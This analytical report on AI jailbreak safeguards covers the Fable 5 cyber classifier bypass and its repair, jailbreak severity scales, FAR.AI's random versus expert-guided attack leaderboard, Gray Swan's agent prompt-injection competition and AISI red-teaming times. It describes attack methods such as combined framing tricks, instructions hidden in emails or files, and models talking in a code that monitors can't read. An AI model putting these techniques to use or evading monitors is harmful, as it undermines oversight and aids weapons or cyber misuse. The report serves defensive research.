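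Fable 5 therefore has the same harmful capability as Mythos 5. To keep most users from reaching it, Anthropic relies on trained refusals, reviews of usage patterns and, especially, safeguard classifiers. When a classifier blocks a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards.

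### The safety margin

Attackers and defenders do much of the same work, so a cyber filter can't simply block the whole subject. In a draft from July, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block |
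| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this extra blocking a *safety margin* and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the launch filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

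A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous requests normally score at least 70, and the developer blocks everything above 40. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 would let through a fairly harmless request by moving it from 55 to 35. But it would only move a dangerous request from 75 to 55, so the filter would still block it.

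The margin works only if jailbreaks lower the scores by modest amounts. A disguise that hides the subject completely might lower a dangerous request's score from 90 to 10, and no usable margin would catch that. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin, and in June it classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

### From Amazon's call to the suspension

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. On the night of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* says at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

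On Friday evening the government placed both versions under export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

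Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The return came with conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly states that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

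### How serious was the flaw?

Sources told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the model that posed a national security threat. One person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. An official said other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos.

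Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tested less capable models and found that many, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

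Most of the public case for a serious threat comes from unnamed sources. Amazon said it does not share details of its discussions with governments, and Anthropic said the government's letter contained no specifics. Anthropic published more, but its account leaves out the prompts, the vulnerabilities and the number of attempts, so outsiders can't repeat its tests. Moussouris is an independent expert, but Anthropic chose to show her the report.

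Anthropic's tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what their technique could obtain. Even if the researchers obtained only results that weaker models can also produce, the same technique might get Fable 5 to produce results that those models can't. Testers could check this by trying the technique on vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes no such test.

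The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work. In its July draft, Anthropic classifies exploit development as high-risk and says that Fable 5 blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The code may be harmless, since Haiku 4.5 can write it too, but the filter seems to have let through something it was supposed to stop. On the published evidence, officials were probably right that a safeguard had failed, though Anthropic was probably also right that this failure gave attackers little help.

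### What the 99% measures

Anthropic repaired the safeguards by training a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

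The post does not give the number of cases. By the rule of three, a tester would need to see the technique fail about 300 times in a row to be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. "More than 99%" also covers a wide range of protection against someone who keeps trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, but about 10% if each has a 0.1% chance. However, Anthropic's monitoring may detect someone who makes that many attempts.

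A larger limitation is that the 99% applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about. It shows that this attack has mostly stopped working, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would do against a held-out attack. Results on known and held-out tests can be very different. For example, the repairs that Chen and colleagues' agents built on a single benchmark did little on other benchmarks for the same failure. Anthropic's classifier may generalise better, because Anthropic aimed it at a behaviour and not only at the wording of Amazon's prompts, but the company published no figures for other attacks.

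The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the original and repaired safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI agrees that both are "extraordinarily strong". This offers some outside reassurance, but it is little evidence about the repair itself because the praise covers the old safeguards too. Anthropic's post doesn't include CAISI's attack success rates or hours of testing.

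The repair could have only a limited effect on the requests in Amazon's report, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. A user who repeats those requests may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards block them. The repair would matter more if someone used the technique on harder problems that Fable 5 can solve but Opus 4.8 cannot.

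### The cost to programmers

The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about excessive restrictions before the suspension. Anthropic did not publish how much these false flags increased, so outsiders cannot compare the increase with the added protection.

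Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false refusals than Fable 5 had at launch, even though the company had widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. The July repair had raised false refusals above their launch level, so Anthropic had probably more than reversed that increase within two months. Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to block a request than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

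Fable 5.1 also lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. In less than three months, Anthropic went from training a classifier against this behaviour to allowing it, although it still intended to block riskier work such as writing exploits.

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, more than half of the cyber requests that Fable 5.1 blocked probably didn't need blocking. But Anthropic published no comparison of the old and new versions under the same attacks, as was also the case with the August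 update to the biology filter.

None of these changes reduced what the underlying model can do. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on Anthropic's cyber tests. In a test of 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. As the model improves, a jailbreak of its filters could give an attacker more capability than the same jailbreak would have in June.

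### Looking for later breaches

The best-known public claim of a jailbreak predates the repair and remains unconfirmed. Shortly after the June launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, already public information. Anthropic also said that talking the model out of a refusal does not disable the separate classifiers.

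There seems to be no well-documented breach of the repaired cyber safeguards since July 1. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July. Anthropic reported in its September system card that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's scale, so someone may have found a less serious one. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, includes Fable 5.2 in a public tracker of AI risks, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a result for the model on cheating at tasks, not on cyber jailbreaks.

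The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the filters are working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they find. A criminal who finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic has tried to get more reports by opening a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

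### Rating a jailbreak

The June dispute was partly about the lack of an agreed severity scale. Anthropic proposed one in its July draft, which rates jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0 however easy it is to use, unless reviewers raise the rating. If Anthropic's tests with weaker models were sound, Amazon's finding would probably get a 0. That rating may be right, but Anthropic wrote the scale soon after arguing for the same conclusion.

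In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, published version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. It has four factors, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale:

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
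| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the two ease scores measure how likely someone is to use it. The framework adds the scores for a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how low or high that rating can be. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

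Kumari's *Explained* describes the ratings as a way for organisations to decide which flaws to fix first. Suppose a developer has time for only one targeted repair and must choose between two jailbreaks. The first is widely available online and works for beginners on many tasks, but it provides only what free tools already offer. It scores 0, 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 9. The second took experts months and a large budget to find, and only an expert can use it, but it gives nearly the full abilities of the unguarded model across several kinds of attack. It scores 3, 3, 0 and 0, for a total of 6.

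If the scores were simply added, the repair team would work on the popular jailbreak first. The special role of capability gain should prevent this, because a jailbreak with no gain is handled through the developer's ordinary procedures and one with a high gain can't fall too far down the list. The difficult jailbreak may also become urgent overnight if someone publishes the method, which would raise its discovery score from 0 to 3.

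If the framework were applied to Amazon's finding, most of the dispute would be about one score, capability gain. That score would be 0 if the technique could obtain only what weaker models already offer, but might be 2 or 3 if it could also uncover vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. To settle this, someone would have to run the test that is missing from Anthropic's post. An outside tester would be preferable, since a developer has an obvious reason to give flaws in its own product low scores.

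The score also depends on when someone assigns it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have rated as severe, but today the same jailbreak would get a 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating measures what one jailbreak adds rather than the total danger, which makes sense for deciding what to repair. But as freely available models improve, more kinds of dangerous help will score 0 even though more people can get them.

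The four factors also omit the drawbacks of a repair. Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was minor, but while its model was under a government order, it built a classifier to block what Amazon had found and accepted more interruptions to ordinary programming. A developer using the ratings to choose repairs would have to weigh each score against the expert hours the repair needs and the harmless requests it would block.

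## Random and expert-guided attacks on the same models

How easily someone finds a jailbreak depends partly on how they search. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared two ways of searching. The FAR.AI team ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Both sets of attacks used the same requests and judges, so the comparison is unusually well controlled. It measures how well each search finds flaws, but not how well anyone repairs them.

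### Two searches with the same parts

Jailbreaks often combine several tricks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 tricks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a story, and 21 add something around it, such as a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the request's form, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The tricks can form more than 100 million combinations.

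An attacker could choose these tricks at random or pick ones that had worked before. In its random search, FAR.AI divided the attacks evenly among the 23 tricks that carry the request and chose the other tricks at random. For the guided set, one experienced red-teamer also divided the attacks evenly among the 23, but chose the other tricks from experience.

The red-teamer did not tailor the attacks to any model or danger, so the comparison measures the value of knowing which tricks tend to work. That is probably less than the value of studying one model for weeks. Both searches covered the same five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), so the comparison doesn't test whether focusing on one danger works better than covering many. The random search also had some expert help, because experts had built the collection of tricks.

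Each domain had 72 harmful requests, half of them technical and half openly malicious. Trying every attack on every request would have taken 2.16 million answers across the four models, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks first. An attack had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. They tried the attacks that passed both screens on all 72 requests, and counted an attack that worked on at least 75% as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

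The first screen uses few resources but rarely discards effective attacks. If attempts are independent, an attack that works on 10% of requests has a 0.5% chance of passing the screen, while one that works on 80% has a 99% chance.

### Finds per attack

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
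| Universal jailbreaks from 500 guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Random attacks that succeeded | 6.3% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Guided attacks that succeeded | 77.0% | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |

These totals count an attack once even if it is universal in several domains, so dividing them by the number of attacks gives a fair rate. Expert-guided search found about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks per attack as random search on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini ratio is less certain because random search found only 18 jailbreaks on that model. Allowing for chance, the ratio could be from about 16 to 40.

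The red-teamer reused a small set of effective tricks, so there are fewer separate flaws than jailbreaks. Many of the 385 successes on Grok are closely related, and one fix might stop a large group of them.

The two searches also found the models weak in much the same places. Across the ten combinations of domain and weaker model, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Timm and colleagues conclude that expert guidance strengthened attacks on the same weak points and did not uncover different ones. A developer could therefore learn a lot from random search about which domains need work, but would need expert guidance to find out how reliable an attack can become. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

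This only partly supports the argument that skilled testers find flaws that others miss. But both searches drew on the same 67 tricks, so the red-teamer had no chance to invent new ones. Experts may contribute most by inventing new methods.

Whether guidance is worth paying for depends on how long the expert takes. FAR.AI's average costs imply that it spent roughly $3.70 testing each random attack on Grok and $5 on Gemini. Running enough random attacks to expect as many finds as one guided attack would cost about $45 on Grok and $130 on Gemini. A developer that cares only about the number of finds should therefore pay no more than roughly those amounts for each guided attack. Timm and colleagues do not report how many hours it took to write the 500 attacks.

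### What $58 buys

Random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attack had to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain on Grok.

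An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of a first success. In simplified form, this is

price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

They then raise the estimate when the successful attacks resemble one another. Suppose ten attacks work on each of two models. If the attacks on the first model are all variations on one idea, while those on the second use ten different ideas, the second model has more independent weaknesses and should be easier to break.

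On this measure, an attacker who screens each attack before testing it fully would spend $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. An attacker who skips the screening would spend $719 to $954 on Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

Even Grok's weakest domain differs between the two methods. In the announcement, a cyber jailbreak costs $24 on average, the lowest for any domain. By the estimated cost of a first success, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206. The dollar figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. Grok remained the cheapest model to break, and Gemini the next cheapest, at every setting Timm and colleagues tried. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

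Using the rule of three, Timm and colleagues estimate that breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by random search costs more than $14,200 on average in every domain, though a lucky attacker could succeed sooner. The $14,200 lower bound is the same for both models, so it doesn't show which is harder to break.

After 1,000 failed random attacks, by the same rule, up to about 0.3% of the possible combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. With 100 million possible combinations, either model could still have up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks made from these tricks.

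### Why biology held

The two weaker models were strong in only one domain, biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either. Timm and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system blocked them before the model began to answer. The table shows these block rates averaged over the technical and openly malicious requests.

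| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost of first jailbreak | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost of first jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosive | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Both companies seem to have put most of this early blocking into biology, which is where the attacks failed. This looks like a targeted mitigation that worked in its intended domain and did little elsewhere. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and Grok's chemical results are a reason for caution, because its system blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its easiest domain to break.

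Errors by the automated judges may explain part of the result. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and reviewed every disagreement with the judges. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and in biology they missed 33%. If that last rate held for every attack, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and would not count as universal.

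That can't be the whole explanation, because under the same rules, expert guidance found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. This is the pattern to expect if SpaceXAI concentrated on biology between the two versions, although the test can't show what the company changed.

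Defences other than early blocking also worked. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked most biology and cyber requests but few of the others, yet it had no universal jailbreak in any domain. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI added classifiers that read Sol's activations in sensitive domains, as Anthropic's probe does. Fable 5's system blocked every harmful request in all five domains. The leaderboard doesn't measure false refusals, so Fable 5 gets full credit for strict filters that also blocked many biologists and programmers.

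Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak, even though it could recognise dangerous requests. When Timm and colleagues repeated each of the 180 technical requests ten times without a jailbreak, the model gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of them. When they asked it to classify all 360 requests, it either rated as harmful or refused to rate 359 of them.

### A minimum standard

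FAR.AI turned its set of attacks into a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already stop. The standard leaves out many attacks and dangers, so a model could meet it and still be insecure.

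Timm and colleagues recommend several independent safeguards, including filters on requests and answers and monitors for a model's reasoning and activations, so that one can catch what another misses. They also recommend testing combinations of tricks, since a model that resists each trick alone may fail against a combination. They attribute the strength of the two best models to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. That is plausible, but the companies also differ in staff, money and willingness to block harmless requests, and one cannot separate these causes using the leaderboard.

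### The jailbreaks behind a zero

Government testers' results make the zero for GPT-5.6 Sol much less reassuring. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. The institute developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked during long tasks in which the model used tools to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits, and they did not seem to reduce the model's scores on public hacking tests.

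According to Penligent, OpenAI replied that it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks the institute reported. OpenAI also says it will reproduce, mitigate and retest for jailbreaks reported after launch. It says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it lets users whose harmless requests are blocked retry them on a less capable model.

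The two results are compatible. OpenAI published the system card on July 9, and FAR.AI tested Sol during the week of July 13, so FAR.AI attacked a model that OpenAI had already repaired. FAR.AI also used a different method. In each attack, it sent one message, sometimes with fixed follow-ups, and scored the written answers. It left out attacks that change in response to the model, including the institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. A safeguard can therefore stop all 1,500 of FAR.AI's fixed attacks and still fail against an adaptive attacker.

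OpenAI also used automation on a far larger scale than FAR.AI, running more than 700,000 GPU hours of searches for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on one chip. The institute's experts still found some within hours, which suggests that human testers remain useful, though some of the automated search may have come after their tests. It may work best for experts to discover a method and for software to then try thousands of variations on it.

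OpenAI also has a trained automated attacker, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attempts to override its instructions. Attacks hidden in material such as emails, web pages or files succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times as often. A developer that tested only direct attacks would have missed most of Sol's vulnerability.

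### Two thousand attackers

A large competition had found a similar gap between direct and hidden instructions a year earlier. Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models acting as *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. More than 60,000 of these attempts succeeded.

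The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with tools, rules and a precise definition of failure. In one, an attacker tried to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. Most of the scenarios were about agents breaking their operators' rules, so the results are weak evidence about whether models would help with weapons. Automated judges decided quickly, and human experts reviewed difficult cases when participants appealed.

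The competition used many people and techniques but directed them at chosen targets, whereas Anthropic's crowd in 2022 picked its own subjects and left some dangers untested. The competition's 22 models and 44 scenarios made 968 combinations, with an average of about 1,860 attempts at each. The attempts were spread unevenly because the organisers added scenarios and models as the competition went on.

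The attackers got every model to fail in every type of scenario. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. The difference was greatest when attackers tried to make the agent take a forbidden action, with rates of 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for hidden ones.

The prize fund was $171,800, or about ten cents per attempt and less than $3 per success. This excludes the cost of building and running the competition, and most of the labour was effectively unpaid. A professional tester making 100 attempts a day would need about 72 working years to make 1.8 million. A company would be unlikely to hire enough testers to match that, but it could run a competition and then give its experts the most worrying results.

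### What spreads from one model to another

The organisers had enough attacks on enough models to test how well an attack found on one model worked on the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on many others, and the weaker models were vulnerable to attacks found on almost any model. Models from the same company often failed in similar ways. A small team that tests one model can find its flaws but can't tell which of them other models share.

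An attack that breaks a well-defended model is more likely to matter for other models, so a developer with a limited budget should usually prioritize it over one that breaks only a weak model. Developers could also warn each other about such attacks. Otherwise, each developer's experts may spend hours rediscovering a flaw that a competitor has already fixed.

The organisers also looked for successful attacks with nearly the same wording but different targets. They found groups that had worked in at least five scenarios and on at least two models. One template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on two models from other companies. As in FAR.AI's test, the large number of successes came partly from reusing a smaller number of ideas.

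Gray Swan then chose 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. Newly invented attacks would succeed less often, because this set contained only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. However, the chosen attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

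A crowd's successes can also be misleading. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late, after participants had had weeks to practise, and warn that this may have inflated its failure rate. Popular tricks will also appear more often than rare ones, regardless of which do more damage. Broad testing shows a developer the common failures, but a rare and serious one may appear only once among 60,000 entries.

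### When the target outgrows the attacker

More capable models were not reliably safer in the competition. GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on capability tests but was not correspondingly harder to attack. More time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist attacks slightly and helped o3-mini hardly at all.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger pattern when language models were the attackers. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using attacks that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The capability gap between them was enough to predict attack success against a given target.

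The two findings may be consistent if the people in the competition were still better at this task than all 22 models. Making a target somewhat more capable would then do little to protect it, because those people would still be better at the task. The competition's models also had different safeguards, which could hide a modest effect of capability.

An attacker's success in Panfilov and colleagues' tests correlated with its scores on the social science part of a general knowledge test. This may mean that persuasive skill matters more than technical knowledge, but a correlation can't establish that. A chemist who knows exactly what to ask for may be bad at getting a model to answer, so a good red team may need both technical experts and experts in persuasion.

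If the pattern holds, an automated tester becomes less useful each time a developer releases a stronger model. Its success rate will fall even if the safeguards stay the same, and the developer may mistake this for better safeguards. Attackers, though, could use the stronger model or another of similar ability. To keep results comparable, a developer would have to upgrade the attacker along with the target and run both the old and new attackers on both models. FAR.AI will face a related problem because companies can now train against its fixed list of tricks. It plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

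Persistence matters as well as skill. Gray Swan has since launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica, which doesn't say by how much. FAR.AI's attacks ended after a fixed set of follow-ups, so they could not have shown this. The tracker also gives attackers up to 15 attempts at hiding instructions in an agent's material. These attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google had the best result on this test only months after its Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two easiest models to jailbreak. The newer model may be better defended overall, or Google may have worked harder on hidden instructions than on jailbreaks. Running FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on Gemini 4 Argon would help show which explanation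 is right.

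## Whether protection carries over to the next model

Developers replace their leading models every few months, and a new model usually has new weights, so developers then have to redo any fix they made by adjusting the old weights. They can keep the written rules, training examples, saved attacks and their staff's experience.

Some filters carry over more easily than others. If the bakery replaces its model with a better one, a separate classifier that reads text can screen the new model's answers from the first day. A probe that reads activations, like Anthropic's, would have to be retrained, because the new model represents text with different numbers.

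Even the separate classifier may work less well with the new model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if its defences do not improve too. For example, the attacker and the model might converse in a code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. AISI also found that models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from Gray Swan's competition.

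### From ten minutes to seven hours

In May 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried simple attacks on four leading chatbots. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, the chatbots complied with harmful requests in 90% to 100% of cases when testers repeated the same attacks five times. AISI has since found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested.

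Counting failures can't show progress if every system fails, so AISI also records how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. The Trends Report compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found.

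AISI saw much less progress outside biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended domains. The leader of its red team says in *State of Jailbreaks* that finding a jailbreak for less protected requests takes closer to ten minutes. AISI suggests that protection is uneven because some monitoring models cover only one kind of danger, and because a danger with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary users. AISI also saw little progress on open models.

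We would expect this pattern if companies concentrated on biology and that work brought little benefit in other areas. AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences and where it used the strongest ones.

### Three OpenAI models and one danger

AISI's blog listed no second Trends Report by late October 2026, so the newer evidence comes from tests of single models. The cyber misuse results for three successive OpenAI models are the closest thing to a series.

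In May 2026 The Indian Express carried a New York Times report that AISI's red team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* appears to describe the same test. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

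OpenAI says it tested the safeguards for the next model, GPT-5.6, more intensively than for any earlier release. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks, some within hours. The published times are too vague to show whether the extra testing made these jailbreaks harder to find.

OpenAI reports that the third model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by a factor of nearly five, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI credits new training techniques and says it built on the filters it had improved for GPT-5.6, so at least some of the earlier work carried over.

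The figures seem to cover only the model's own refusals, not what the filters around it would catch. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't make clear whether the test set consists of attacks OpenAI had collected from earlier models. If it does, Astra's score shows mainly that those attacks no longer work on it.

### Why the hours are hard to compare

The Trends Report doesn't name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison or state that one replaced the other. The UK government made a stronger claim, describing the change as happening "between model generations". The systems may have come from different companies, and the head of AISI's red team says that the latest models from different providers can take from 30 minutes to five hours to break. Differences between companies could therefore account for up to a tenfold difference.

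The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert needed a new jailbreak for the second system but broke the first with a publicly known one, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it.

Testers improve with practice, so jailbreak times can understate how much safeguards have improved. A jailbreak that took AISI seven hours in 2025 might have taken the same team 20 hours a year earlier. Tools also affect how much testers can do in that time. When an AI system refused to give the red team instructions for making anthrax, the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Expert time doesn't include that computing, and testers can now make far more attempts per hour than when they typed every prompt.

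Testers' access also differs between tests. Penligent notes that AISI had extensive "grey-box" access to GPT-5.6, which usually means that testers know part of how a system works inside. An ordinary user would probably have needed longer. Similar times, such as six hours for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and seven for another system's biology safeguards, are therefore not evidence that the safeguards are about equally strong.

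Each figure comes from a single search, so chance adds more uncertainty. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate and the two systems in the Trends Report were equally strong, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the second system was probably harder to break. But the figure of 40 is very rough. Assuming a constant average rate for each system, the 95% range for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to more than 1,600.

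### Evolving attacks on four generations

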